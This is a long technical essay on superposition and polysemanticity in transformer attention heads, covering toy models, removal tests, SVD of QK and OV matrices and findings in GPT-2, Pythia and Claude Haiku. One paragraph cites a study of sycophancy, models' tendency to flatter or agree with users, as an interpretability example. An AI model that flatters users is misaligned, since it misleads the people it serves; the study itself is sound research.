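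We can see how a head holds so many relations by first assuming that every item has its own coordinate. Each item gets a random string of plus and minus ones as its key, and each source gets its target's key as its query. The right pair then scores far above the wrong ones, as with the random keys in the previous section. A single head can handle m such relations, one for each item, with a key dimension proportional to log m.

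The vectors for items in a real residual stream typically overlap by 1/√d_model, so the query for one source also contains a little of the query for every other source that the head serves. With r relations in the head, these contributions add up to noise of about √(r/d_model) relative to the signal, and the head starts to fail when r approaches d_model. Splitting the relations among several smaller heads reduces the noise in each, but only if the layer doesn't simply add their scores together. If it did, the heads would be equivalent to one large head, with the same interference. Applying a softmax in each head, or taking the highest score across heads as Adler does in the main analysis, keeps the noise of the other heads from accumulating.

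In experiments with single attention layers, accuracy rose sharply once the total key dimension passed a threshold. In Adler's simplified model, this threshold followed m′ log m / d_model. The best number of heads grew in proportion to m/d_model, consistent with the noise estimate. Splitting the total key dimension among several heads still helped in a full transformer block trained on top of GPT-2's fixed token embeddings, even though each query in that task had only one correct target.

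If the experimental formula held with a constant of one, a single head of GPT-2 Small could store about 64 × 768 / log(50,257) ≈ 4,500 arbitrary relations between tokens, many more than its 64 dimensions. But one function can include many relations. A duplicate token head relates each of 50,257 tokens to itself, which most people would call one function. It can exceed the limit of 4,500 because a regular pattern takes far less information to specify than an arbitrary list. Adler's result therefore allows for heads that store many relations, but it doesn't show how many functions those heads contain. It also gives a reason to divide the relations among several heads, since each head then has fewer to store.

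Adler suggests that copying an important relation across several heads could reduce noise further, which would help explain why trained models often have redundant heads. The name movers and backup name movers of the IOI circuit are an example of such redundancy, though their existence does not show that noise is the reason for it.

### Whether training finds these solutions

People chose the weights in the constructions above. For a while, the best-known trained network that seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons was a model by Braun and colleagues (2025), which they called compressed computation. It had 50 ReLU neurons and was supposed to compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 sparse features. A residual connection supplied the x, which left the 50 neurons to compute 100 ReLUs.

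The obvious strategy without superposition is to compute 50 of the ReLUs exactly and output zero for the rest. For x uniform between −1 and 1, ignoring a feature gives a mean squared error of 1/6, so ignoring half of them gives an average of 1/12 ≈ 0.083. The trained network's error was about 0.06, and it treated all 100 features alike.

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces this advantage to a detail of the set-up. The model embedded its features on random directions in 1,000 dimensions, which overlap slightly. The residual connection therefore delivered each x with a small amount of all the other features mixed in, and the neurons could lower the loss by correcting for the mixture. The analysis shows that the original task is essentially equivalent to computing

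yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ xⱼ

where M is a fixed matrix that describes the mixing. With M set to zero, the network no longer beat 0.083. As M grew from zero, the loss fell almost in proportion, until M became too large. A network trained with the mixing and then moved to the clean task went straight back to the loss of the simple strategy or worse, so the mixing had not merely helped training to find a good solution. The neurons also read and wrote mostly within a 50-dimensional subspace set by M.

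This is convincing evidence that the original model did not gain its advantage by computing 100 ReLUs in superposition, although the analysis does not fully explain what the network does instead. It also leaves open whether a different training objective would lead to superposition. One commenter argued that mean squared error was a poor choice because it puts too little weight on the worst errors. On this view, computing in superposition means doing many things with low precision, and the main achievement is keeping those errors small. The commenter proposed using discrete labels, a task with several steps, or a loss that penalizes large errors more heavily.

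Researchers have since tried the first of these. They removed the residual connection, which left no mixing to exploit, and trained the same 50 neurons to minimise the fourth power of the error. With the squared error, the network still computed half the features and ignored the others. With the fourth power, it computed all 100 about equally well, though its outputs were somewhat too small. Each feature activated its own combination of five to seven neurons. When the researchers moved one feature's activation values onto another feature's neurons, the network output the second feature every time, so the combination of neurons identifies the feature. Every exponent above 2 that they tried gave the same kind of solution. This solution, which gradient descent found unaided, comes close to the random binary weights of Hänni and colleagues.

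The evidence from other trained networks is mixed. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) explains several small trained networks by the codes in their weight matrices, in which features use different but overlapping sets of neurons. Adler and Shavit say that one technique from their construction emerges in trained toy networks of this sort. *Compressed Computation* (2025) found that networks trained on the universal-AND task had dense circuits, in which neurons read from many inputs, unlike the sparse circuits in the proofs. *Computation in Superposition* builds a network by hand to recognise valid pairs of first names and surnames, but finds only part of its mechanism in a trained network.

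Gradient descent can therefore find computation in superposition, but whether it does depends on small changes to the objective. Language models minimise the negative log probability of the next token, which penalises confident mistakes severely, rather than the squared error or its fourth power. We cannot infer from the toy results whether this objective favours computation in superposition. The networks with a single hidden layer also avoid the main difficulty that *Circuits in Superposition 2* identifies, since noise from idle circuits first becomes a problem in the second layer.

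## What "several independent functions in one component" can mean

Ahmad and colleagues describe heads and MLP layers as "superpositions of orthogonal subfunctions". If superposition means more functions than dimensions, the phrase is close to a contradiction, because a 64-dimensional space has at most 64 mutually orthogonal directions. The phrase makes more sense if "superposition" is used as in physics. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an Alignment Forum post about confusion over the term, includes a remark by Jason Gross that a superposition in quantum mechanics is a linear combination of observable states. That definition doesn't require more states than dimensions.

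Researchers make four different claims in this vocabulary, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What would show it |
|---|---|
| The component is polysemantic | It matters for several unrelated things |
| Orthogonal sharing | Each function has its own directions, at right angles to the others', and all of them fit within the component's rank |
| Strict superposition | The functions need more directions than the rank allows, so some of them interfere |
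| One function extends over several components | Only the sum of the components' outputs gives the right answer |

Polysemanticity is the easiest to establish. Researchers can ablate the whole component on two unrelated tasks and check whether performance drops on both, as *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) did for head 10.2 of GPT-2 Small. But a drop on both tasks is compatible with any arrangement of the functions inside the head.

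Finding several functions in one attention head doesn't show that the model was short of dimensions in the residual stream. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* describes transformers trained on sequences that depend on several hidden factors. The models represented the factors in orthogonal subspaces of the stream, yet some heads contributed to more than one factor. The task fixes only the sum of the heads' contributions to each factor, and many ways of dividing the contributions among the heads give the same sum.

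### Counting functions against the rank

Suppose a researcher finds five functions in a head, each with its own direction. They use five of the head's 64 dimensions, which is not evidence that dimensions were scarce. The same is true of 20 functions, or 60. A 65th function cannot have an independent direction. In an OV matrix, its input vector has to be a weighted sum of the other 64, so any source that triggers it also triggers at least one other function. With 64 or fewer functions, interference can occur but is avoidable.

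Interference alone therefore does not show strict superposition. If two functions in an otherwise unused 64-dimensional head had directions 60° apart, they would interfere even though 62 dimensions were free. This interference would be an accident of training, like the incidental polysemanticity of neurons, and the case would fit neither orthogonal sharing nor strict superposition.

*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* describes how strict superposition would look in a singular value decomposition. The head would encode each thing it attends to as a sparse combination of singular vectors, which would let a head of rank r attend to more than r different subspaces. For example, a head of rank 2 could have three functions at 120° to one another. The decomposition would return two orthogonal directions, and at most one of them could line up with a function. A researcher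 who labeled each direction would report two functions, and at least one label would describe a blend. A method that assigns one function to each singular direction can never yield more functions than the head's rank.

### One function in several components

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, use the term "attention superposition" for the hypothesis that one head contains several units of attention and that one unit extends over several heads. Either part could be true without the other. For example, a head could hold 30 functions that no other head shares, or ten heads could jointly carry out one function and nothing else.

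An appendix to *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) gives a theoretical example that combines the two. Heads X and Y have to produce answer A, B or C, depending on the context.

| Context | Output of X | Output of Y | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A + 2B − 2C | A − 2B + 2C | 2A |
| B | A + 2B − 2C | inactive | A + 2B − 2C |
| C | inactive | A − 2B + 2C | A − 2B + 2C |

The right answer gets the highest score in every row, but in context A, X alone would favour B and Y alone would favour C. This is the pattern to look for. It differs from redundancy, where each head gives the right answer by itself, as the name movers and their backups roughly do. Chughtai and colleagues began their study of factual recall hoping to find real cases of this pattern, but the mechanism they found did not fit it.

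In another case, heads divide a computation into simpler steps. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a toy model in which the first head predicted an answer and the second cancelled that prediction when the source token was the wrong one. The paper describes this as more like building a complex feature out of simple ones, because each head had a clear task of its own.

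The evidence from trained models is suggestive. He et al. report that about 25% of the units they extracted extend over several heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits attention weights into learned parts and finds that most of the query and key parts have some weight in every head, but calls this only weak evidence. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) examines heads that put only about 0.8 of their attention on the correct token. It reports that sharpening one head's attention while the others were active often made the model worse. The heads seem to depend on one another's imperfect attention, though the paper presents this as preliminary.

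In much of this work, heads are scarce rather than dimensions. Olah, Carter and colleagues describe a toy model with fewer heads than true "attentional features". The model's geometry resembles that of the 2022 toy models. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) studies attention models trained on several regression tasks, each of which would ideally have one positive and one negative head. With two tasks and only three heads, one head became negative for the first task and positive for the second. The paper calls this superposition, but a head that serves two tasks may have many unused dimensions.

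### What "independent" can mean

*Successor Heads* (2023) studies a head that increments items in a sequence ("Monday" to "Tuesday") and also produces acronyms. The paper calls the two tasks different but not independent, because they can arise in the same context. For example, both "Second" and "FLC" could follow "the First Limited Corporation". This kind of independence is a property of the text. Claims that a component has independent functions usually mean that the functions do not affect each other inside the model, which is hard to achieve given the design of an attention head.

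The terms of a QK matrix add up to one score for each source, and a single softmax converts all the scores into shares of attention. Suppose three sources, A, B and C, each have a score of zero. If one function adds 3 to A's score, A gets e³/(e³ + 2) = 0.91 of the attention. If a second function then adds 3 to B's score, A's share falls to e³/(2e³ + 1) = 0.49. Although the second function detects nothing about A, it reduces the first function's effect by almost half. The scores remain independent, and A still gets 20 times as much attention as C, but the head's output depends on the shares.

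Ahmad and colleagues designed their method to avoid running a second similarity map alongside the first in a head, because a single softmax would combine the two into incompatible patterns.

The OV directions are also tied together because they all read the same attention-weighted average of the sources. If A and B each receive 0.49 of the attention, a direction that copies names from A reads B just as strongly. Two such functions stay separate only if neither source contains what the other's direction detects. Chughtai and colleagues describe "mixed" heads that attend both to the subject of a fact ("The Colosseum") and to the relation ("is in the country of"), and they treat the output as two separate additive updates. The sum is exact once the attention weights are fixed, but any additional attention to the relation reduces attention to other tokens, possibly the subject.

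Layer normalisation can also link otherwise independent functions, because it divides the whole vector by a common factor. Suppose token A has an attention score of 3 and two other tokens score 0, so A receives 0.91 of the attention. If an unrelated feature doubles the length of A's vector, normalisation halves A's score to 1.5, and its share drops to 0.69. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, examine how the placement of normalisation affects semantic subspaces, which they define as independent parts of the representation that can fully determine an attention distribution.

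### A two-way removal test

Complete independence is therefore too strict a requirement for functions in the same head. A workable test is whether removing either function leaves the other unchanged. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes that ablating a whole head can disrupt several unrelated functions at once, so the removal has to take place inside the component.

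We need to run the test in both directions. Suppose a head attends to names and copies them. If we delete the OV directions that copy, the head still attends to names, so attending looks independent of copying. If we instead delete the QK terms that find names, the copying fails too, so attending and copying are two steps of one function.

The researcher also has to define the two behaviours in advance, for example as logit differences on two tasks. Otherwise the test is trivial, because with the attention weights fixed, deleting one singular term of an OV matrix never changes the output of the others, even if the matrix is random.

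The test result also depends on the choice of inputs. In the softmax example, removing the second function raises A's share from 0.49 to 0.91, so the pair fails the test when both A and B are present, but it passes on inputs that trigger only one of the functions. It seems best to report both results, because functions that rarely occur together may hardly interfere in practice.

"Unchanged" needs a tolerance, and one reasonable choice is the effect of removing a random direction of the same strength. Measuring the component's own output as well as the model's final answer also helps, because other heads may compensate, as the backup name movers do, and hide the removal's effect.

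Passing the test is evidence for separate functions, but it does not distinguish orthogonal sharing from strict superposition. If we project out the direction that one function reads, a second function with the typical overlap of 1/8 loses only 1/64 (less than 2%) of its response to its own feature. Functions in strict superposition could therefore pass easily, so the comparison with the rank is still necessary.

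### What counts as one function

Suppose a head copies names in three tasks: completing IOI sentences, continuing a repeated passage and answering a question about a story. It has three functions if we count tasks, but one if we count rules ("copy the name you attend to"). The result of the removal test depends on the weights. If all three tasks use the same QK and OV directions, no removal can break one task and spare the others, which suggests a single function. If each task has its own QK direction for finding the name but they share the same OV directions, the head has three ways of attending but only one way of writing.

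Comparing circuits for different inputs doesn't settle such cases. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) searched for circuits that copy text in different frequency bands of the input and found a different circuit for each band, but these circuits shared a common core. In the language model Pythia-1b, every head labelled as an induction head belonged to that core, so the different circuits may be one mechanism. Circuits can also overlap without sharing a mechanism. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for different tasks and found that the parts they shared were mostly whole MLP blocks. An MLP block is so large that two tasks could both need it without using any of the same neurons.

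What look like two functions may also be one that the researcher did not think of. Chughtai and colleagues found a head in Pythia-2.8b that raises the logits of both sports and countries. They suggest that it may deal with places, because "basketball" can be the start of "basketball stadium". A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the hypothetical example of a direction that tracks entropy. Someone who knows little thermodynamics might think it responds to two unrelated things, heat and the mixing of gases.

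A single function can also need more than one direction. Imagine a head that attends to earlier words of the same grammatical gender, in a language with three genders. The model could represent them as three vectors at 120° in a plane:

masculine (1, 0), feminine (−½, √3/2), neuter (−½, −√3/2)

The QK matrix takes their dot product, which is 1 for a match and −½ for a mismatch, by adding two terms, one for each coordinate. Without the second term, masculine words still match as before, but the head can't distinguish feminine from neuter. Removing the first leaves that distinction intact, but masculine words then match nothing. The two terms pass the removal test exactly on these two behaviours. A grammarian would see one rule, while a researcher who examined the terms separately would report two functions. That report would still be incomplete, because a feminine word's preference for feminine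 over masculine sources depends equally on both terms.

Describing functions more finely can increase their number almost without limit. He and colleagues extracted separate units from Pythia-160M for induction on the word "you", on last names and on abbreviations. If each of these counts as a function, an ordinary induction head might have more than 64, and it would then be in strict superposition because of how its functions were labeled.

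It is safer to count the directions that the functions need than the functions themselves. Gender matching takes up two directions, whether we call it one function or two. Three functions that each needed 30 different directions would need 90 in total, too many for a head of rank 64. Even one function might need more directions than the rank allows. He et al. found that their replacement heads performed much worse with fewer query and key dimensions, and they suggest that induction may have to match many separate "previous token is X" features.

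## Attention heads that do several jobs

Researchers first looked for superposition in the attention heads of toy models, where they could choose the functions and count them. Most of this work dates from 2023 and early 2024, and some of these researchers have since changed their minds about what it showed.

### Skip-trigrams

A skip-trigram is a rule of the form "if token A came earlier and the current token is B, predict C". In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan describe training one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than by chance. The rules all began with the same token, for example 0 … 1 → 4 and 0 … 2 → 5. A head that attends back to 0 writes the same thing whether the current token is 1 or 2. The same limitation links "keep … in mind" to "keep … in bay".

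They concluded that one head could not hold two such rules without errors, so a model with more rules than heads would have to spread the rules across heads. The trained models seemed to confirm this, as every rule involved at least two heads.

Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* reported that two heads can implement a large number of these rules perfectly. This works because a head can also attend to the current token, which gives its OV matrix access to B.

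| Context | Head 0 | Head 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 earlier, current token 1 | attends to 1, raises 4 | attends to 0, writes nothing | raises 4 |
| 0 earlier, current token 2 | attends to 2, raises 5 | attends to 0, writes nothing | raises 5 |
| no 0, current token 1 | attends to 1, raises 4 | attends to 1, lowers 4 | nothing |

Head 0 is a copying head and head 1 is a negative-copying head. Adding a rule requires another entry in both OV matrices but no extra head, so the number of heads does not limit the number of rules, although it had seemed to. Anthropic was no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the right description. But the trained models did not divide the work this cleanly, and each head handled a subset of the skip-trigrams.

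*Gated Attention Blocks* later replaced the attention layer in such models with a modified one that gave the same outputs under a sparsity penalty. Each skip-trigram then had its own head. This makes the layer easier to read, but it does not show that the original layer held its rules in superposition.

The follow-up work on "OV-coherent" superposition used a different task. The input contains two signal tokens, each between 1 and 4, among irrelevant ones, and the model has to identify the pair. In a model with two heads, each head learned a priority order and attended to the first token in that order that was present. The order was 2, 3, 4, 1 for one head and 1, 4, 3, 2 for the other. If the tokens are 3 and 4, the first head attends to 3, which rules out a 2, so it raises the scores of (3, 1), (3, 3) and (3, 4). The second head attends to 4, which rules out a 1, so it raises the scores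 of (4, 2), (4, 3) and (4, 4). The pair of 3 and 4 is the only one whose score both heads raise.

A commenter pointed out that one head could do this alone. It would attend equally to both signal tokens and raise every pair containing either of them, with slightly more weight on doubles, so the right pair would get the highest total. The original experiments had also found that one head was enough if it had at least four dimensions. A co-author of the post later agreed that interference and distributed representation are not sufficient for "true" superposition, and was much less impressed by the work in retrospect. The co-author added that models with two heads tended to learn the more complicated scheme even when each head had enough dimensions for the simple one. This now seems more interesting than the original claim, because the heads shared work that either could have done alone.

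The toy model in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), which has fewer heads than attentional features, is a stronger candidate for superposition because of its geometry. The model has two heads and was trained to reproduce the combined output of five randomly generated heads, each with sparse attention patterns and a sparse OV matrix. When the OV matrices were dense, signs of superposition mostly disappeared. However, the model was given the five attention patterns and only had to learn how to mix them. A real head has to compute its pattern with a QK matrix and a softmax, so it may not be able to form these mixtures.

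### Two regression tasks with three heads

The 2025 work on linear regression shows more precisely how heads can share work. Each prompt contains 40 examples that pair a six-number input with two responses, followed by a new input whose responses the model has to predict. The first response depends on numbers 1 to 4 of the input and the second on numbers 3 to 6. The coefficients change from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer them from the examples.

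Each head scores the examples by how similar their inputs are to the new one, and outputs a weighted average of the responses. When the scores are small, a head's output for one task is approximately

μ(ȳ + ωs)

where ȳ is the plain average of the responses, s is the part that depends on similarity, ω is the strength of the scoring and μ is the strength of the output. Only s is useful. A second head with both signs reversed outputs −μ(ȳ − ωs), and the two heads together give 2μωs. The average has cancelled, which is why each task would ideally have one positive and one negative head.

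*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* found that a model with four heads used a separate pair of heads for each task. With two heads, the model used both heads for both tasks and could not restrict either task to its own entries. With three heads, every head served both tasks, but the tasks stayed separate. The numbers below are made up but roughly follow the pattern of signs in the trained model.

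| Head | μ, task 1 | μ, task 2 | ω, entries 1–2 | ω, entries 3–4 | ω, entries 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Each μ column sums to zero, so the plain average cancels. Multiplying the two columns row by row and adding the products shows how much task 1 uses entries 5–6: (−1)(−1) + (2)(0) + (−1)(1) = 0. The same calculation gives 3 for the other two groups, as expected. For task 2, it gives 0 for entries 1–2 and 3 for the other two groups.

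*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* calls this superposition, but the two tasks do not interfere at all within the small-score approximation. Three heads have three μ values per task, which must sum to zero, so two dimensions are free. That is just enough for two tasks, so the sharing did not require more functions than dimensions. A shortage of heads does seem to have caused it, since the tasks separated once a fourth head was available, giving a tidier solution that uses more heads than the calculation needs.

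### What heads do in trained language models

In language models, nobody knows in advance which functions the heads perform. The early evidence that one head can do several jobs came from studies of individual heads, such as the successor head that also produces acronyms. The "mixed" heads of factual recall are slightly different because both of their jobs serve the same prediction. Chughtai and colleagues found that several mechanisms contribute to recalling a fact, and a mixed head supplies two of these contributions. Each contribution may be too weak to determine the answer alone, but together they add up on the correct one.

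The 2024 study that tested head 10.2 with sparse autoencoders also estimated that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small are polysemantic, based on the dictionary features to which each head contributed most. The figure is useful but rough, because it depends on people deciding which features are unrelated. Any features they judge unrelated could share a function nobody thought of, the problem described in the previous section.

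A head can seem to do several jobs when one rule explains most of its behavior, as with head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small. Wang and colleagues had classed it as a negative name mover, and other researchers had described "anti-induction" heads, which work against the continuation of repeated text. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained both labels with one rule. If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the context, the head attends to that token and lowers its logit. This rule accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect across ordinary text, which is an unusually complete explanation for a single head, though the rest could include other functions.

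A head that matters for several tasks may still have only one function. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) studied how GPT-2 continues three kinds of sequence, including numerals and number words. Removing any one of heads 0.1, 4.4, 7.11 and 9.1 reduced performance by more than 20% on all three. The tasks are so similar that a single function in each head probably explains much of this. Head 0.1 is more likely to have several functions, because it is also a duplicate token head in the IOI circuit.

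More recent work examines heads across ordinary text or large sets of tasks. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, studied several heads in Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had found that one of them helps to compute the width of a line by attending from one newline to the previous one. It turned out to have two other behaviours:

- The tokenizer splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first.
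- It also attends between the pieces of long words, for example from "ability" back to "interpret".

The researchers collected the head's query, key and output vectors and projected them onto the directions in which they varied most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three sets of vectors. The head's handling of years and long words does not look like a single general rule for joining the pieces of a split word. The features most similar to a year feature under the head's QK matrix were all about years. The head also attended strongly only for years up to 1986, although the tokenizer splits years up to 1999 in the same way.

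This is good evidence that the head is polysemantic, but Luger and colleagues chose it because its behaviours separated so cleanly. The researchers' best guess is that another head, which selects answers to multiple-choice questions, has one function, roughly "find the content marked as relevant and copy it". It seemed at first to have several, because it was also active in sentiment classification and in dialogue, and different features triggered it in each case. But its OV matrix always copied the content at the attended position, and its key weights mapped features that were nearly orthogonal in the residual stream to similar keys.

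They only partly understood a third head. They tested it on 185 sentences that listed five cities as being in the same country, when one was actually foreign. In 98% of these sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. But many of the head's strongest examples in ordinary text did not fit this pattern. For now, counting the functions of a head like this one would be guesswork.

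A more direct test would split a head into separate parts, one per behaviour, and check that the parts together reproduce the head. Low-rank sparse attention, discussed later, builds replacement heads for this kind of purpose. Ahmad and colleagues use singular directions to look for separate functions inside the IOI name mover heads.

Tests on many tasks give mixed evidence about how specialised heads are. *Beyond Patching* (2026) restored small sets of heads and compared the improvement on each task with that from other sets of the same size. For heads 9.1 and 10.7, the improvement was 79.5 and 46.2 standard deviations above that baseline on two numeric comparison tasks, and less than one on ten other tasks. Head 10.7 is also the copy-suppression head, and 9.1 is one of the heads shared by the sequence tasks, yet these results alone would suggest a circuit dedicated to comparing numbers.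 This shows how much a head's apparent specificity depends on the researcher's choice of tasks and measure.

In the same experiments, head 8.11 helped most with one task that retrieves attributes of entities (46 standard deviations), helped almost as much with another (40), and had smaller effects on two more. *Beyond Patching* describes it as an entity–attribute reader that one task uses most, which seems more accurate than assigning it to a single task.

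*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* provides some evidence against widespread sharing among heads. The attention heads in its circuits appeared mainly in the parts specific to one task. Under one of its two methods for finding circuits, the shared core made up only 11% to 31% of the combined circuits. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, also questions the labels given to heads. A head can pass the usual tests: removing it damages a behaviour, its activations encode the relevant information, and restoring them repairs the damage. Even then, its supposed computation may still fail to transfer.

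### Sharing without a shortage of dimensions

Even if most heads are polysemantic, the cause may not be a shortage of room for features. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a 2026 workshop paper, examines this question in transformers trained on factored sequence processes, where researchers know exactly what the model should compute.

A factored process generates its tokens from several hidden variables that evolve in parallel. To predict the tokens well, a model has to track how likely each hidden state is. If the hidden variables are two switches, each on or off, they have four joint states. Tracking these generally takes three probabilities, since the fourth follows from them. If the switches are independent given the tokens seen so far, one probability per switch is enough. Ten such switches would need 10 probabilities instead of 1,023.

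*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that transformers learn the compact version when this independence holds, with each factor in its own orthogonal subspace of the residual stream. The factors therefore don't have to overlap in this case. When noise or dependencies break the independence, the models gradually use more dimensions during training.

The heads must update these probabilities using evidence from earlier tokens. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures* (2025) shows that the eigenvalues of the process's transition matrices determine how they do this. In a simplified example, a switch flips with probability q at each step. Evidence about its state d steps ago keeps (1 − 2q)^d of its value, where 1 − 2q is an eigenvalue of the switch's transition matrix. Evidence from five steps back keeps 59% of its value if q = 0.05, but only 3% if q =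 0.25. A head that tracks a switch with the lower flip rate should therefore attend much further back than one that tracks a switch with the higher rate. If two switches flip at the same rate, one attention pattern suits both, and a single head can update the probabilities for both by writing to two subspaces.

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* found that some heads contributed to several factors, some specialised in one, and some combined with other heads to update a single factor. Which pattern emerged depended on the eigenvalues of the process, the number of heads and the course of training.

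Only the heads' total output to each factor matters, so very different sets of heads can produce the same result. Suppose factor 1 needs attention weights of 0.5 on the latest token and 0.5 on the one before, while factor 2 needs 0.9 and 0.1. Here are two ways to do this with two heads.

| Head | Latest token | Token before | Output to factor 1 | Output to factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
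| Specialised B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared X | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Shared Y | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

For factor 1, the shared heads give 1.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5 on the latest token, and 1.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 on the one before. The same calculation for factor 2 gives 0.9 and 0.1, so both pairs compute the same thing. The paper's measure, "effective subspace attention", is based on this sum of attention weights, each multiplied by how strongly the head writes to a given subspace. It can recover the intended computation even when no single head's attention pattern makes sense.

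Removing head X would damage the predictions for both factors, so a researcher would rightly call the head polysemantic. But the two factors lie in orthogonal subspaces and the stream has room for both, so they don't interfere with each other. The heads are mixed in much the same way as two neurons that each respond to both features in a rotated pair. If training produces shared heads under these conditions, finding shared heads in GPT-2 Small is weak evidence that its features or functions are in superposition.

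Language models seem to have similar freedom in how they divide work. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* compared models trained from different random starting points and found that their heads differed, especially in the middle layers, while the residual stream was comparatively stable. Weight decay made the heads much more consistent. This fits the example above, where the squared output weights add up to 5 for the shared pair but only 2 for the specialised one, so weight decay, which penalises large weights, would favour specialisation. However, heads could also differ between runs if models pack functions into them in superposition, because each run could arrange the functions differently.

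*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found a similar mismatch between representation and heads in a study of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with or flatter the user. The three modes of sycophancy it studied relied on largely the same heads, and the mode with the most compact representation in the residual stream had no dedicated head. A compact representation is not necessarily orthogonal to everything else, so this result supports only part of the comparison with factored processes.

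### The best reply

A defender of superposition can accept the experiment but object that its conditions made superposition unlikely. The factors were few enough to have orthogonal subspaces, and the model had to keep track of all of them throughout the sequence. The 2022 toy models also gave features orthogonal directions when the features were dense. A language model has far more features, and most are absent at any moment, which makes it worthwhile to pack them into non-orthogonal directions. On this view, the experiment shows that heads can share work for reasons other than superposition, but it does not rule out superposition in language models.

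This reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but anyone who accepts it can no longer infer superposition just from the fact that heads are shared. Defenders of superposition need evidence that orthogonal sharing cannot explain equally well. Such evidence is hard to get. In *Progress on Attention* (2025), for example, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues decomposed attention layers of an 18-layer transformer into 100,000 learned features, each of which could use any combination of a layer's heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the decomposition usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. They called this a "moderate update" towards attention superposition.

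However, the shared pair in the table would produce the same kind of result. No single head there has the right attention pattern for factor 1, so a method that allows only one head per feature would fit it badly. Jermyn and colleagues also found that one dictionary for two layers needed about half as many active features as two separate dictionaries did for the same accuracy. This suggests that attention features also extend across layers, but it does not show that there are too many features to fit on orthogonal directions.

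A fairer test would train narrow heads on a process that has more factors than the heads have dimensions in total, with most factors inactive at any moment. The heads could not give every factor its own direction, however they divided the work. If the model still updated all the factors accurately, its heads would have to use overlapping directions.

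## When singular directions match functions

Researchers often look for a head's functions by computing the singular value decomposition of its QK or OV matrix and treating each singular direction as a candidate. The decomposition always returns orthogonal directions, but a head's functions need not be orthogonal. Whether the singular directions match the functions depends on how training arranged those functions, and examples with small matrices show that the match can fail badly.

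### Three ways the match can fail

Suppose a head has two functions of equal strength. One responds to the direction a = (1, 0) and the other to c = (0.6, 0.8), which is 53° away. To keep the arithmetic short, let each function have the same input and output vector, so that the head's matrix is

```
M = aaᵀ + ccᵀ = [ 1.36  0.48 ]
                [ 0.48  0.64 ]
```

The matrix's singular values are 1.6 and 0.4. The top singular direction, (0.89, 0.45), is midway between a and c, 27° from each. The second, (0.45, −0.89), is further from both, so neither direction matches one of the functions used to build the matrix.

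If M is a QK matrix, the score is 1.36 when a is paired with a or c with c, and 1.20 when a is paired with c. If we delete the second direction, every score becomes 1.28, so the head can no longer tell a from c. If we delete the top direction, a match scores 0.08 and a mismatch −0.08. Both functions nearly vanish together, so a researcher who ran this test would conclude that the head has a single function.

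Making the functions more nearly orthogonal does not help while they are equally strong, because the singular directions are parallel to a + c and a − c whatever the angle between a and c. At an overlap of 1/8, which is typical for random directions in 64 dimensions, the top direction is 41° from each function, which is worse than before. Unequal strengths help more. If the first function is five times as strong as the second, at the earlier overlap, the top direction is within 6° of a. But the second direction must be perpendicular to the top one, so it is 43° from c.

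Equal singular values leave the singular directions undetermined even when the functions are exactly orthogonal. With functions (1, 0) and (0, 1) of equal strength, M is the identity matrix, and any two perpendicular directions give a valid decomposition. The software returns one pair out of infinitely many. Exact ties are unlikely in trained weights, but near ties are almost as bad. If the strengths are 1.01 and 1, off-diagonal entries of 0.02 turn the singular directions by 38°.

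The third failure is strict superposition, where a head has more functions than singular directions. In the head that matches grammatical gender, three vectors at 120° to each other share a matrix of rank two. If masculine, feminine and neuter have strengths of 3, 2 and 1, the top singular direction is 15° from masculine, which seems tolerable. The second is 15° from the neuter line and 45° from the feminine line, so a researcher would probably label it neuter, the weakest function, and miss feminine.

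### Signals between heads

Several groups have nevertheless found singular directions that match something the model uses. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) review these findings in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* and ask why the directions should match.

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024), one of the earlier studies, looked at how heads pass information to one another. It started from an existing score for how strongly one head's output feeds into another head, calculated by multiplying the two heads' matrices and dividing the size of the product by the sizes of both. In GPT-2 Small this score was too noisy to use, because pairs of heads that work together in the IOI circuit did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

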